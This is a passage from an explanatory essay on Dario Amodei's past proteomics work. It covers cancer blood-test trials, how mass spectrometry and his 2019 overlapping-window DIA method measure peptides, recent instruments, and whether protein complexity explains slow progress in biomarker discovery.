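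Stage IV diagnoses alone fell by 22% in the second year of screening and 26% in the third, according to CLP (2026), a magazine for clinical laboratories. One of the investigators called this "clinically meaningful" in a statement from the University of Exeter, because stage IV cancers are so much harder to cure. But Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London argued that the researchers had presented their findings much more favourably than the overall results justified, according to a summary of his comments in Ground News' *NHS trial of blood test offers 'genuine hope'* (2026).

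An older trial gives a reason to side with Houlston until data on deaths arrive. Menon and colleagues (2021) followed more than 200,000 women in the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening, some of whom had yearly tests for the blood protein CA-125. Among the women tested yearly, stage IV diagnoses fell by about a quarter and stage I diagnoses rose by almost half, but 0.6% died of ovarian cancer, the same share as among unscreened women.

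### Was complexity the main obstacle?

Amodei blamed complexity for the slow progress. In Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, a transcript of an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he repeats what he told Kamath and adds that medicine was advancing only "relatively slowly". Mallick, his former supervisor, partly agrees. Barker, Mallick and colleagues describe cancer as a complex adaptive system that no single protein is likely to capture, and they link the failures in discovery to poor understanding of cancer's biology.

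But a table in the same article lists seven reasons why protein biomarkers fail in discovery, and all seven concern how people do the research. They include irrelevant clinical questions, studies that are too small, badly chosen samples, missing patient data and results that nobody can reproduce. The 2002 ovarian test fits this list well. Its developers had enough computing power to find patterns, and their software found a difference between the two groups of samples. Barker and colleagues warn that AI could make such problems worse as well as better.

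Other obstacles are physical or mathematical. A complete understanding of how cells splice and modify proteins would not make a small tumour release more of them, or make ovarian cancer more common. The Galleri test does not rely on these proteins, yet its trial did not clearly show a benefit. Nobody has measured how much each obstacle contributed, but this evidence suggests that biological complexity is one cause among several, and probably not the largest cause of the false discoveries.

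Researchers test thousands of proteins at once partly because they cannot predict which ones a tumour will release into the blood, and testing so many produces many false leads. Fang and colleagues showed that even a little understanding helps. Using only each protein's location, stability and abundance, their model could pick out a tenth of the tumour proteins, and that tenth contained 60% of those detectable in plasma. A laboratory that started with 1,000 candidates could then test 100 and expect about five false leads instead of 50.

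## How mass spectrometry measures proteins, and the method Amodei helped build

A laboratory with a good list of candidate proteins still has to measure them. A mass spectrometer identifies peptides by breaking them and weighing the fragments. Amodei's main contribution was a way to tell the fragments of different peptides apart when the instrument measures those peptides together. His 2019 paper on the method is about measurement in yeast, not cancer.

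### One sample, step by step

The work starts with trypsin, a digestive enzyme that cuts a protein chain after lysine or arginine, two of the 20 amino acids. For their main experiment, Amodei and colleagues left yeast proteins with trypsin for four hours at 37°C. The resulting peptides are easier to dissolve, separate and break predictably than whole proteins.

There are too many peptides to measure at once, so the researchers used liquid chromatography to spread them out in time. They pumped the mixture through a 15-centimetre column, about as wide as a human hair and packed with tiny beads. Oily peptides stick to the beads more strongly than others. Over an hour, they raised the share of acetonitrile, a solvent that loosens the peptides, from 2% to 32%, so the peptides left the column at different times. Less than half a drop of liquid came out in that hour.

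A high voltage at the end of the column turns the liquid into a spray of charged droplets. The solvent evaporates and leaves peptides with extra protons, each of which adds one unit of positive charge. The instrument can steer these ions with electric fields and measure their m/z.

Glu-fibrinopeptide B, a chain of 14 amino acids that laboratories use to check their instruments, has a mass of about 1,570 on a scale where a proton is about 1. With two extra protons, its m/z is (1,570 + 2) ÷ 2 = 786. With three, it is (1,570 + 3) ÷ 3 = 524, so one peptide can appear at more than one m/z.

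A first scan records the m/z and intensity of all the intact peptide ions, called precursors, from the peptides leaving the column at that moment. Different peptides can have almost the same m/z, so this scan rarely identifies them. A quadrupole, a filter made of four metal rods, therefore lets through only the ions in a chosen m/z window. The instrument then smashes those ions into gas molecules, which tends to break the peptide chain between two amino acids, and a second scan measures the fragments.

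Copies of the same peptide break in different places, so the fragments form a ladder. Hsu, Shulman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a prototype Orbitrap Astral Zoom mass spectrometer for quantitative proteomics*, list fragments of Glu-fibrinopeptide B that they used to calibrate several instruments. Six steps of its ladder are enough to read part of the sequence:

| m/z of fragment | Increase | Amino acid added |
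|---|---|---|
| 627.32 | | |
| 684.35 | 57.03 | Glycine |
| 813.39 | 129.04 | Glutamic acid |
| 942.43 | 129.04 | Glutamic acid |
| 1,056.47 | 114.04 | Asparagine |
| 1,171.50 | 115.03 | Aspartic acid |
| 1,285.54 | 114.04 | Asparagine |

All these fragments have a single charge and share one end of the peptide, so each increase is the mass of one more amino acid. Glycine on its own has a mass of 75, but it loses a water molecule, with a mass of 18, when it joins a chain.

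Real spectra have missing fragments and stray signals, and two amino acids, leucine and isoleucine, have exactly the same mass. Software therefore rarely works out a sequence from the spectrum alone. It takes the species' known protein sequences, calculates which peptides trypsin would produce and which fragments those would yield, and looks for the best match to the measured spectrum. *Open-Source and FAIR Research Software for Proteomics* (2025) credits SEQUEST as the first program to search a database this way. Newer programs use neural networks to predict how strong each fragment's signal should be.

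Some matches will be wrong. Researchers estimate how many by adding decoy sequences to the database, such as real sequences written backwards. Decoys shouldn't exist in the sample, so any match to one is a mistake. If the database holds equal numbers of real and decoy sequences, and the software accepts 1,000 matches to real sequences and ten to decoys, about ten of the 1,000 are probably mistakes too. Amodei and colleagues set their threshold at this level, a false discovery rate of 1%.

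The software measures how much of a peptide is present by tracking the signal from its fragments over time. The signal rises as the peptide starts to leave the column and falls as the last of it leaves, and the area under this peak indicates the amount. An accurate area requires several readings during the peak, and this requirement causes most of the difficulties described below.

### Choosing what to fragment

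Thousands of different peptides leave the column in an hour, many of them at the same time. The instrument has only a fraction of a second for each scan, so someone has to decide in advance how it should use its time.

In data-dependent acquisition, the instrument picks the strongest ions in each first scan and fragments them one after another. In the 2019 paper, it took the top 12, then excluded each of them for 15 seconds so that it could fragment others. The windows are narrow, at most about 3 m/z, so each second scan is fairly clean. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance what is in the sample. But the instrument spends most of its time on the most abundant proteins, and its selection of weaker peptides is partly random, so a peptide measured in one patient's sample may be missing from the next. In a 2011 study that Amodei and colleagues cite, Michalski, Cox and Mann found that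 more than 100,000 detectable peptides came off the column in a single run and that this method could not reach most of them.

In targeted acquisition, the instrument works from a list of a few dozen or a few hundred peptides. It returns to them throughout the run, again with narrow windows, and measures them sensitively and consistently, but it collects no fragments from anything else. The method therefore suits a laboratory that is verifying candidates rather than one still looking for them.

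In data-independent acquisition (DIA), the instrument steps through the m/z range in a fixed series of wide windows, fragments everything in each window, and starts again. It does not choose ions by their intensity or from a list of targets. Researchers can therefore search the data for any peptide in the range, even one they think of years later.

| Strategy | Peptides fragmented | Usual window before 2019 | Main cost |
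|---|---|---|---|
| Data-dependent | The strongest at each moment | Up to 3 m/z | Inconsistent, and weak peptides often missing |
| Targeted | A list chosen beforehand | Up to 3 m/z | Nothing measured outside the list |
| DIA | Everything in the range | 10 m/z or more | Fragments of different peptides mixed together |

Narrower windows would reduce the mixing of fragments from different peptides, but covering the same range would take longer. Amodei and his colleagues covered the range from 500 to 900 m/z with 20 windows of 20 m/z each, in a cycle of about 2.5 seconds. At the same speed, windows of 2 m/z would require 200 scans and take 25 seconds. A peptide may have left the column by then, so there would be at most one reading from which to draw its peak.

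*Data-independent acquisition-based quantitative proteomics in plants* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists about 20 versions of DIA. Most are different compromises between window width and time. One used windows of only 2.5 m/z but needed many runs for each sample, while some instruments fragment the entire range at once. Chen and colleagues also point out that DIA and targeted methods differ only in degree, since software often analyses DIA data by checking for one peptide at a time.

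### Two forms of one peptide

An example from the 2019 paper shows what goes wrong in a wide window. A yeast protein contains the peptide GVMNAVNNVNNVIAAAFVK, where each letter stands for an amino acid. Some copies had an extra oxygen atom on the methionine (M), the sort of chemical change that Amodei complained about to Kamath. Oxygen has a mass of 16 and these ions carried three charges, so the two forms were only 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 m/z apart.

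The modified form of the peptide left the column at about 51 minutes and the ordinary form at about 55. With 20 m/z windows, both forms fell in the same window, so a search for the ordinary peptide found two peaks, and software could easily have chosen the wrong one. With 10 m/z windows, a boundary happened to fall between the two forms, and the false peak disappeared.

Michael MacCoss's group at the University of Washington, which worked on the paper with the Stanford researchers, had already tried to use narrow windows without losing time. Its earlier method collected ions from five separate windows, each 4 m/z wide, and measured their fragments in one combined spectrum. The combination of windows changed from scan to scan, so software could work out which window each fragment came from. But filling five windows in turn took time, which could reduce sensitivity. The method also needed an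 instrument that could collect one set of ions while it analysed another.

### Moving the windows by half their width

The 2019 method requires almost no change to how the instrument works. The instrument alternates between two cycles. In the first, the windows run from 500–520 m/z up to 880–900. In the second, every window is 10 m/z lower, from 490–510 up to 870–890. The number of windows, their width and the time per scan stay the same.

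Each window now consists of two 10 m/z strips, and each strip, except those at the ends, belongs to one window in odd cycles and a different one in even cycles. A precursor at 865 falls in the 860–880 window in one cycle and the 850–870 window in the next, and its fragments appear in both. A precursor at 875 alternates between 860–880 and 870–890. In a plot of the alternating readings from 860–880 and 850–870 over time, fragments from 865 make a smooth peak, while fragments from 875 appear in every second reading and make a row of spikes.

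Amodei had met a similar problem in the overlapping spikes at Princeton, which his colleagues separated by subtracting templates. The fragments called for linear algebra, which the paper writes as one matrix equation:

*XA* = *Y*

*Y* contains the measurements, with one row per scan and one column per fragment. Each entry is the intensity of that fragment in that scan. *A* contains the unknowns, with one row per 10 m/z strip and one column per fragment. Each entry is the fragment's true intensity from that strip. *X* records which strips each scan's window covers, with a 1 for each strip covered and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying *X* by *A* adds up the two strips in each window, and the result should equal the measurements in *Y*.

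The software analyses each scan using 40 scans around it, which make up two cycles. There are 41 strips between 490 and 900, one more than the number of scans. The team also added a regularisation row to *X* and *Y*, which helps give the equations a single stable solution.

The measurements always contain some error, so the software finds the *A* that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the predictions, *XA*, and the measurements, *Y*. No entry of *A* may be negative, so the method is called non-negative least squares. There can't be a negative number of ions, and the condition also rules out some solutions that would fit the data equally well. Without it, the software could add 5 to every second strip and subtract 5 from the strips in between without changing any window's total. Most strips contain none of any given fragment, so this alternating pattern would push some of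 them below zero, which the condition forbids.

### A worked example

Suppose a fragment comes from a precursor at 865. The table shows the part of *X* around that value, with the readings for two peptides, one with a steady signal and one with a signal that is fading as the peptide finishes leaving the column.

| Window | 840–850 | 850–860 | 860–870 | 870–880 | 880–890 | Steady | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
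| 840–860 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 850–870 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 860–880 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 870–890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the steady case, the 840–860 window reads 0, and neither of its strips can be negative, so both are 0. The same is true of the 870–890 window. All of the signal must come from the one remaining strip, 860–870, so its value is 100.

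In the fading case, the instrument scans 850–870 first and reaches 860–880 about 2.5 seconds later, when the signal has dropped to 80. No set of non-negative numbers now fits all four readings. Call the signal in 850–860 *p* and the signal in 860–870 *q*. The best fit leaves the other strips at 0 (and the regularisation row is left out here for simplicity), so the software has to minimise:

*p*² + (*p* + *q* − 100)² + (*q* − 80)²

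Setting the slope to zero for each unknown gives 2*p* + *q* = 100 and *p* + 2*q* = 180. The solution is *p* = 6.7 and *q* = 86.7. The software assigns most of the signal to the right strip, but it also assigns 6.7 units to 850–860, where there is no signal.

Amodei and colleagues describe this as perhaps the most significant limitation of their method. The equation assumes that a strip gives the same reading in two successive cycles, but the reading changes as a peptide leaves the column. They reduced the error by smoothing the readings and interpolating between them to follow the shape of the peak, but could not remove it completely. The error matters most when a rare peptide sits next to an abundant one. If the fading peptide were 1,000 times as abundant as a peptide in 850–860, the uncorrected error of 6.7% would be 67 times the rarer peptide's signal.

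Calculation also can't remove a physical limit of the instrument, which still collects ions from the full 20 m/z window and can hold only so many at once. An abundant peptide in one half of the window therefore takes up room that a rare one in the other half could have used.

### Testing it with cow proteins

To test the method on samples with known contents, the team added equal amounts of six digested cow proteins to digested yeast. They kept the amount of yeast the same and varied the cow proteins from 0.05 to 96 femtomoles per run. A femtomole is about 600 million molecules. They tested ten concentrations three times each with four ways of running the instrument, for a total of 120 runs.

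The main comparison used 32 cow peptides between 500 and 700 m/z, where all three DIA methods could measure them. The team counted each peptide once for every run in which the software found it.

| DIA windows | Range covered | Peptide detections | Average limit of quantification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/z | 500–900 | 321 | 7.85 fmol |
| 20 m/z, overlapping | 490–900 | 376 | 4.78 fmol |
| 10 m/z | 500–700 | 411 | 3.92 fmol |

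Overlapping the windows lowered the limit of quantification, the smallest amount the instrument can measure reliably, by 39%. The paper reports this as a 64% gain in sensitivity (7.85 ÷ 4.78 = 1.64). Overlapping achieved 78% of the improvement in this limit that came from narrowing ordinary windows from 20 m/z to 10 m/z, and 61% of the improvement in detections, while covering about twice the range of the 10 m/z windows. For one cow peptide that overlapped with a strong interfering signal, the limit dropped from more than 96 femtomoles to 3.6.

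The measurements may have become slightly less repeatable than with 10 m/z windows. Repeats typically varied by 11% of the measured value, compared with 9%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and ordinary 20 m/z windows also had 11% variation. The team suspected the quadrupole, which lets fewer ions through near the edges of a window. A peptide close to the edge of one window is near the middle of the next, so its signal rises and falls even when its abundance doesn't change.

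These are good results for a change that requires almost nothing extra, but they are small next to what early cancer detection needs. Each run used 1.5 micrograms of yeast peptides, which is the weight of protein in about 0.02 microlitres of plasma. By the earlier estimate, a tumour the size of a grain of rice would bring one of its proteins to at most 0.1 nanograms per millilitre. If that protein has a mass of 50,000 daltons, those 0.02 microlitres would contain at most about 26,000 molecules of it. The average detection limit with overlapping windows is 2.9 billion molecules, roughly 100,000 times as many. Laboratories can narrow the gap by removing albumin or concentrating the protein they want, but improving the limit by a factor of 1.6 closes little of it.

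### Yeast on rapamycin

The team designed the second experiment to show that the method could help with a real biological question. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of organisms from yeast to mice, and researchers don't fully know why. The team grew three cultures each of yeast with the drug, yeast without it, and a mutant strain lacking the gene *TOR1*, which encodes a protein in the signalling system that rapamycin suppresses.

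They chose 64 proteins involved in the proteasome, the barrel-shaped machine that cells use to break down unwanted proteins. Caps on its ends recognise proteins that the cell has marked for destruction with chains of a small protein called ubiquitin. The caps unfold these proteins and feed them into the core, which cuts them up.

In yeast grown with rapamycin, the caps became scarcer and the core more abundant. The team detected five of the six proteins that do the unfolding, and DIA showed a decrease in all five. Of the 12 core proteins they detected, eight increased. The core destroys proteins damaged by oxidation more efficiently without the caps, so the team suggested that rapamycin may extend life partly by helping cells clear such damage before it builds up, though they said this needed further study. Very few proteins changed in the mutant, so the mutant results did little to explain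 how rapamycin extends life.

DIA gave more consistent results across the parts of the proteasome than data-dependent acquisition did, even though it used slightly fewer peptides per protein. But the team detected only half of the 64 proteins, and wrote that "entire groups of proteins are beyond the limit of detection". They found only one of yeast's 11 ubiquitin-conjugating enzymes, which help to attach the ubiquitin, and none of the helper proteins that assemble the proteasome. They also missed RPN4, which controls the proteasome's genes.

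This figure probably slightly understates the new method's performance. The researchers searched their DIA data only for proteins they had already identified by data-dependent acquisition, so they would have missed any protein that only DIA could detect. Still, yeast is one of the simplest organisms with complex cells, and biologists know its genome thoroughly. The team knew exactly which enzymes to look for and still could not measure them. The instrument was not sensitive enough, and a better theory of the cell would not have helped.

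### Amodei's part in the software

The paper appeared on 22 January 2019, more than four years after Amodei left Stanford. He is the first author, which in biology usually indicates the largest contribution. The experiments used a yeast database from February 2011, but part of the analysis used a 2015 version of a search program, so some of the work was done after he left. Given the delay in publication, the paper is better evidence of what he did at Stanford than of what interested him in 2019.

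His 2012 paper presents version 3.0 of ProteoWizard, a free set of programs. Until then, researchers often needed different software for each make of instrument, because every manufacturer stores its data in its own format. Version 3.0 could read files from five large manufacturers and let programmers build tools that worked with all of them. Amodei did not invent ProteoWizard, an earlier version of which had existed since 2008. He is listed fourth among the paper's 43 authors, right after three who contributed equally. His position suggests a substantial contribution but doesn't show what it was.

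ProteoWizard may have outlasted his other work in the field. Its file converter and Skyline, a program for measuring peptides, can each use the 2019 algorithm to separate overlapping windows. In 2025, Hsu and colleagues, including MacCoss and Brendan MacLean, both co-authors of the 2019 paper, still used the two programs to evaluate a new instrument.

Overlapping windows are also still in use. *Elevation of the mechanically-sensitive e protein emerin links nuclear mechanotransduction* (2026), a study of nerve cells, describes using staggered windows of 4 m/z. The researchers ran each pooled sample three times to cover the whole range, which is one way to use narrow windows on an older machine.

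Other researchers have found ways to get more from the overlap. Mertz, Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Quadrupole Selection to Associate Precursor Masses with MS/MS Products*, narrow the window steadily while the instrument is collecting ions. A precursor at the centre gets through the whole time, and one near the edge gets through only briefly. The fraction of the time for which it passes is:

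*T* = 1 − 2|*m* − *c*|/*w*

Here *m* is the precursor's m/z, *c* is the centre of the window and *w* is its starting width. With windows of 10 m/z centred on 860 and 865, a precursor at 862 passes for 60% of the time in the first and 40% in the second. The ratio of the two readings gives the precursor's position within the strip, which the 2019 method could not determine. In a test on a single digested antibody, the estimates were within 0.3 m/z. This was a proof of concept on a much simpler sample than a cell, and the calculation relies on the signal staying constant between scans.

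*Performance Characteristics of Zeno Trap Scanning DIA for Sensitive and Quantitative Proteomics* (2025) describes a related approach in which the window slides continuously along the m/z range. A peptide's fragments appear when the window reaches it and disappear when the window has passed.

### What instruments can measure now

Amodei's method is now of little use on the fastest instruments, because they can use narrow windows everywhere. In *Higher-Throughput Proteome Profiling Enabled by Parallelized Pre-Accumulation and Optimized Ion Processing*, Guzman, Rykær and colleagues (2026) tested the Orbitrap Astral Zoom, which makes up to 270 scans a second. It covered the range from 380 to 980 m/z with 300 windows of 2 m/z in just over a second. The 2019 experiments took 2.5 seconds to cover a smaller range with windows ten times as wide.

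Part of the gain comes from starting to collect the next batch of ions while the instrument is still processing the last, which adds about a millisecond of collection without lengthening the cycle. The older model in the same series lost almost 2 milliseconds between scans, about 40% of its time at full speed.

Speed alone does little to improve data-dependent acquisition, because the instrument can only fragment a peptide after detecting it intact in a first scan, where abundant ions crowd out the others. Guzman and colleagues got a large improvement only when they also divided the first scan into sections and collected ions for longer in the sections with fewer ions.

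| Sample and method | Time | Proteins identified |
|---|---|---|
| Human cell line, fastest setting | About 3.4 minutes | More than 7,000 |
| Human cell line, short run | About 5.4 minutes | About 8,400 |
| Human cell line, one-hour run | About 1 hour | 10,247 |
| Same cells, divided into 34 fractions | 2.7 hours | More than 12,000 |

These results all come from Guzman and colleagues. They call the two fastest settings 500 and 300 samples a day, but counting the full time between samples, the rates are about 426 and 270. The 5.4-minute run identified about 100,000 different peptides. The 2011 study had reported that as many were detectable, but that most could not be identified. Human cell lines use about 12,500 genes to make proteins, so the proteins found in the 34 fractions came close to a complete list. In 2017, similar coverage took 34.5 hours.

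Sixteen of the 22 authors work for Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes the instrument. Hsu and colleagues, who also had co-authors from the company, got similar results, identifying an average of 9,784 proteins from human cancer cells with a 24-minute separation. They argue that such totals are a poor way to compare instruments. The new model identified only 1% more proteins than its predecessor in that test, but across their experiments it measured about 30% more ions per peptide. Ions arrive at random, so a count of *N* ions has a typical error of √*N*, which is 10% for 100 ions and 1% for 10,000. Counting 30% more ions cuts the relative error by about 12%. This could matter more than identifying extra proteins when measuring a biomarker, whose level may differ only modestly between patients and healthy people.

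The short runs still miss scarce proteins, including many of the transcription factors that switch genes on and off. The results also come from cultured cells, where proteins vary far less in abundance than in plasma, so a machine that detects 10,000 proteins in a cell line will detect fewer in a drop of blood.

Manufacturers keep releasing new models. Drug Discovery News' *Mass spectrometry platforms push deeper into proteomics and biopharma at ASMS 2026* reports that Thermo Fisher announced three more at the field's main conference this year, and that another large launch focused partly on proteoforms, the exact molecular forms a protein takes. *Extending single-cell proteomics from HeLa to small primary human immune cells* (2026) tests a special mode of the Astral Zoom for samples as small as one cell.

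The measurement problem has shrunk a great deal since Amodei left Stanford, mostly because of faster hardware. But Guzman and colleagues count roughly one protein per gene, and detecting a few peptides is often enough to count a gene. In their near-complete set of more than 12,000 proteins, they identified 935 splicing events and 2,089 sites where a phosphate group was attached. For the rest, the list shows which gene a protein came from, but not which version of the protein the cell had made.

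## The layers of protein complexity, and whether they are beyond human understanding

Amodei told Kamath that splicing, chemical modification and binding make proteins complex. In his interview with Ross Douthat, he added a fourth layer, the protein's position within the cell.

### Splicing

The cell cuts sections called introns out of the RNA and keeps the rest, which are called exons. A large molecular machine, the spliceosome, finds the places to cut by recognising short sequences at the ends of each intron. Other proteins stick to the RNA and guide the spliceosome towards some of these sites or block it from others. The amounts of these proteins vary between cell types, so a nerve cell and a muscle cell can splice the same RNA differently.

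The gene *BCL2L1* shows how much this can matter. If the spliceosome cuts at one site, the cell makes Bcl-xL, a protein of 233 amino acids that helps keep the cell from killing itself. If it cuts at an earlier site, the cell makes Bcl-xS, which lacks 63 amino acids from the middle of that protein and makes the cell more likely to die. A test that counted both proteins together could miss a dangerous change in their ratio.

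GENCODE, an international project that catalogues human and mouse genes, lists 19,442 human protein-coding genes in a recent release. Their RNA could produce 172,117 different proteins, almost nine per gene. Release 48, from 2025, had seven fewer genes but only 65,814 proteins, so the total depends on how the project counts. In *GENCODE 2025*, Mudge, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues (2024) explain that they usually list a splice form as coding if a cell could plausibly translate it. They are often "essentially certain" that a gene makes a protein, but much less sure which forms of it exist.

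Amodei told Kamath that RNA gets spliced differently "depending on where it is in the cell", which is not quite right. Splicing happens mostly in the nucleus, and it varies mainly with cell type, stage of development and conditions such as stress. He may have meant where the cell is in the body, or he may have confused two steps. Location within the cell matters chiefly for the finished protein. According to Sozai, he told Ross Douthat that a researcher has to measure the protein's level "in a particular part of the cell".

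Splicing mostly affects a protein's position, rather than the other way around. Aebersold, Agar, Amster and colleagues point out in *How many human proteoforms are there?* (2018) that splicing often adds or removes the stretch of a protein that directs it to the mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of the cell's energy, so two otherwise identical proteins end up in different places. The article's 53 authors include Parag Mallick and Michael MacCoss, who had both worked with Amodei on mass spectrometry.

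### Chemical modification

Enzymes called kinases take a phosphate group from ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and attach it to a protein, usually at the amino acid serine, threonine or tyrosine. This is called phosphorylation. The phosphate is negatively charged, so it can change the protein's shape or what sticks to it. Other enzymes, called phosphatases, remove the phosphate. Humans have about 500 kinases and 140 protein phosphatases. Phosphorylation is one of more than 400 types of protein modification, according to *Puzzle of Proteoform Variety* (Naryzhny, 2024). Other types attach sugars, fats or small proteins such as ubiquitin.

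The protein p53, which helps prevent cancer, depends heavily on these changes. In a healthy cell, another protein, MDM2, keeps attaching ubiquitin to p53, so the cell soon destroys p53. When something damages the cell's DNA, kinases phosphorylate p53 close to where MDM2 binds. MDM2 then binds less tightly, and p53 builds up and switches on genes that stop the cell from dividing or make it kill itself. The amount of p53 RNA may barely change, so a researcher who measured only that RNA could miss the response.

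Aebersold and colleagues say that cells can modify the protein p53 at more than 100 sites, while Naryzhny counts over 70. But Naryzhny reports that three quarters of proteins have no more than two modifications.

### Position and partners

Many proteins contain a short run of amino acids that works like an address. Transport proteins recognise it and carry the protein into the nucleus, the mitochondria or another compartment. Cytochrome c, for example, carries electrons inside mitochondria and is essential for producing energy. If it leaks into the surrounding fluid, it triggers the cell's death, and Bcl-xL works partly by preventing the leak. A laboratory that grinds up a tissue sample before measuring it would find the same amount of cytochrome c whether or not the protein had leaked.

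By 2017, the Human Protein Atlas, a Swedish-led project, had used microscopes to locate about 12,000 human proteins within cells. It found about half of them in more than one part of the cell.

Proteins bind to each other where their surfaces fit, often with oily patches touching and opposite charges facing each other. This binding matters for biomarkers such as PSA, the prostate protein used in cancer screening. Most of the PSA in blood is bound to a larger protein. The unbound share tends to be lower in men with prostate cancer, so doctors use it to help decide who needs a biopsy.

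20,000 proteins could form about 200 million different pairs (20,000 × 19,999 ÷ 2), but far fewer seem to form. In 2021, Harvard's BioPlex project reported 118,162 interactions among 14,586 proteins in one human cell line, or about one for every 900 possible pairs of those proteins.

### How many versions are possible

The possibilities at each layer multiply. Suppose a gene has three splice forms, each with ten sites that either carry a phosphate or do not. If the sites are independent, each splice form has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, so the gene has 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 possible proteoforms. Ten more sites on each splice form would raise the number to over 3 million. If each of the original 3,072 proteoforms could be in any of five locations in the cell, there would be 15,360 combinations of form and location, although biologists do not count a change of location as a new proteoform.

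The result depends heavily on the sites being independent. Some kinases add a phosphate only if another is already nearby. If the ten phosphates had to go on in a fixed order, there would be just 11 patterns, from none to all ten.

| Rule for the ten sites | Patterns per splice form | Proteoforms |
|---|---|---|
| Each site independent | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| No more than two phosphates at once | 56 | 168 |
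| Phosphates added in a fixed order | 11 | 33 |

A protein can have the most versions when its sites and splicing vary independently, but independence also makes those versions easy to describe. If each site carries a phosphate a certain fraction of the time, regardless of the other sites and the splicing, then ten fractions and the shares of the three splice forms predict how common each of the 3,072 proteoforms is. That is only 12 separate numbers, because the three shares add up to 100%. Proteins are harder to describe when their sites influence each other. Influences between pairs of sites would add as many as 45 numbers per splice form, much as the couplings between neurons added numbers to the retina model. If every combination behaved in its own way, a biologist would have to measure them all.

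### How many versions researchers have found

Histone H4, one of the proteins that DNA wraps around, offers the best comparison between the possible and actual versions of a protein. Databases list 58 modifications at 17 sites, which allow more than 10 billion combinations. Aebersold and colleagues calculate that the 13 most common sites and one rare genetic variant alone allow 98,304 combinations. Seven laboratories measured the intact protein and found 75 forms that each made up more than 0.01% of the total.

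Part of that gap comes from the 0.01% threshold. At most 10,000 forms can each make up that much of a sample, so the laboratories could never have counted most of the 98,304. But 75 is still less than 1% of 10,000. Aebersold and colleagues take this as a sign that cells closely control which modifications occur together. Cells may control the modifications on other proteins less closely, and Naryzhny cites about 3,000 forms of another histone, H3.2.

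Nobody knows how many proteoforms humans have in total. Aebersold and colleagues assumed that a typical cell type uses about 10,000 genes and that each has about 100 detectable forms, which gives a million proteoforms. *Precision Profiling of the Cardiovascular Post-Translationally Modified Proteome* (2026) also gives more than a million per cell type, and *Chemical Synthesis of Human Proteoforms and Application in Biomedicine* gives more than 10 million for humans as a whole. These are estimates, and researchers have observed far fewer. The Human Proteoform Atlas, a public collection, holds about 60,000, according to *Beyond Reanalysis* (2026). Only two of its 48 data sets come from human tumours.

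Individual projects also find far fewer than 100 forms per gene. *Blood proteomics* describes an atlas of proteoforms in plasma and 21 cell types. *Discovery of Proteoforms Associated With Alzheimer's Disease Through Quantitative Top-Down Proteomics* (2025) reports measurements from 103 people.

| Sample | Genes | Proteoforms | Average per gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells and plasma | 1,690 | 29,620 | 17.5 |
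| Alzheimer's study | 1,213 | 11,782 | 9.7 |
| Assumption for one cell type | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The observed numbers are minimums, because the usual method cannot count proteoforms. Suppose a protein has two phosphorylation sites, and a laboratory cuts it into peptides that contain one site each. If half the copies of each peptide carry a phosphate, half the original proteins may have had both phosphates and the other half none, or every protein may have had one. The peptides look the same in both cases. Researchers can avoid this by measuring whole proteins, but large or heavily modified ones often give ambiguous results.

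### Which versions matter

A version of a protein may have no function. Enzymes and spliceosomes make mistakes, and natural selection removes the causes only if the mistakes do enough harm.

Michael Tress, who works on GENCODE, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that most genes have one main protein and that most other splice forms contribute little. RNA sequencing detects alternative splicing in about 93% of human genes, but researchers have found few of the resulting proteins. Aebersold and colleagues cite a study of human cancers grown in animals, in which protein measurements confirmed fewer than 0.1% of the newly proposed splice junctions (the points where two exons join).

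Defenders of splicing attribute much of this to the limits of the instruments. One large protein dataset, from 60 cancer cell lines, covered only 12% of the total sequence of human proteins, so most splice junctions had little chance of appearing in it. Aebersold and colleagues also cite experiments in which the rarer splice forms of a gene bound to partners as different from the main form's as if they had come from another gene. This is good evidence that splice forms can do different jobs, but not that cells make enough of the rarer ones for those jobs to matter.

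There is a similar argument about phosphorylation. By 2020, a team led by David Ochoa had compiled about 120,000 phosphorylation sites on human proteins, and biologists knew the function of only a few per cent. Landry, Levy and Michnick argued in 2009 that many sites have no function, because phosphorylated sites change only a little more slowly during evolution than similar sites without phosphates. But comparing exact sites can underestimate how many have a function, because a phosphate may work just as well a few amino acids away.

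How common a modification is doesn't show whether it matters either. If a phosphate switches off one in every hundred copies of a protein, the cell loses 1% of that protein's activity, which will seldom matter. But if the phosphate gives those copies a new ability, 1% may be enough to affect the cell.

Naryzhny suspects that most rare forms are noise. His group examined one chain of haptoglobin, a blood protein, in 20 people and found 50 forms in total. No one had more than 20 of them, and only eight appeared in everyone. He suggests that only the common forms have a function, though he says this needs confirmation. If he is right, biologists could leave most proteoforms out of a theory of the cell.

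But Amodei was looking for biomarkers, and a biomarker doesn't need a function. Glucose sticks to haemoglobin in the blood without an enzyme. The resulting form of haemoglobin has no known purpose, yet doctors use its level to diagnose diabetes. A biomarker researcher therefore can't ignore a proteoform just because it arose by accident.

### Too much for one person

Even a complete list of proteoforms would not settle whether biology is "too complicated for humans to understand", because Amodei could mean several things by that. One is that no single person can keep it all in mind. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he describes university departments studying the immune system or metabolism, where "each person understands only a tiny bit". This is clearly true, but people together also understand many machines that no one person knows completely.

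In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) starts from his own field, apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, yet it seemed that the more facts they learned, the less they understood. Lazebnik wondered whether the fault lay in how biologists work, so he imagined them trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components.

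His biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a long metal rod, and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds radios that need a graphite part instead. The two sides argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which part the radio uses. Eventually the biologists have catalogued every part, its connections and what happens when it is missing.

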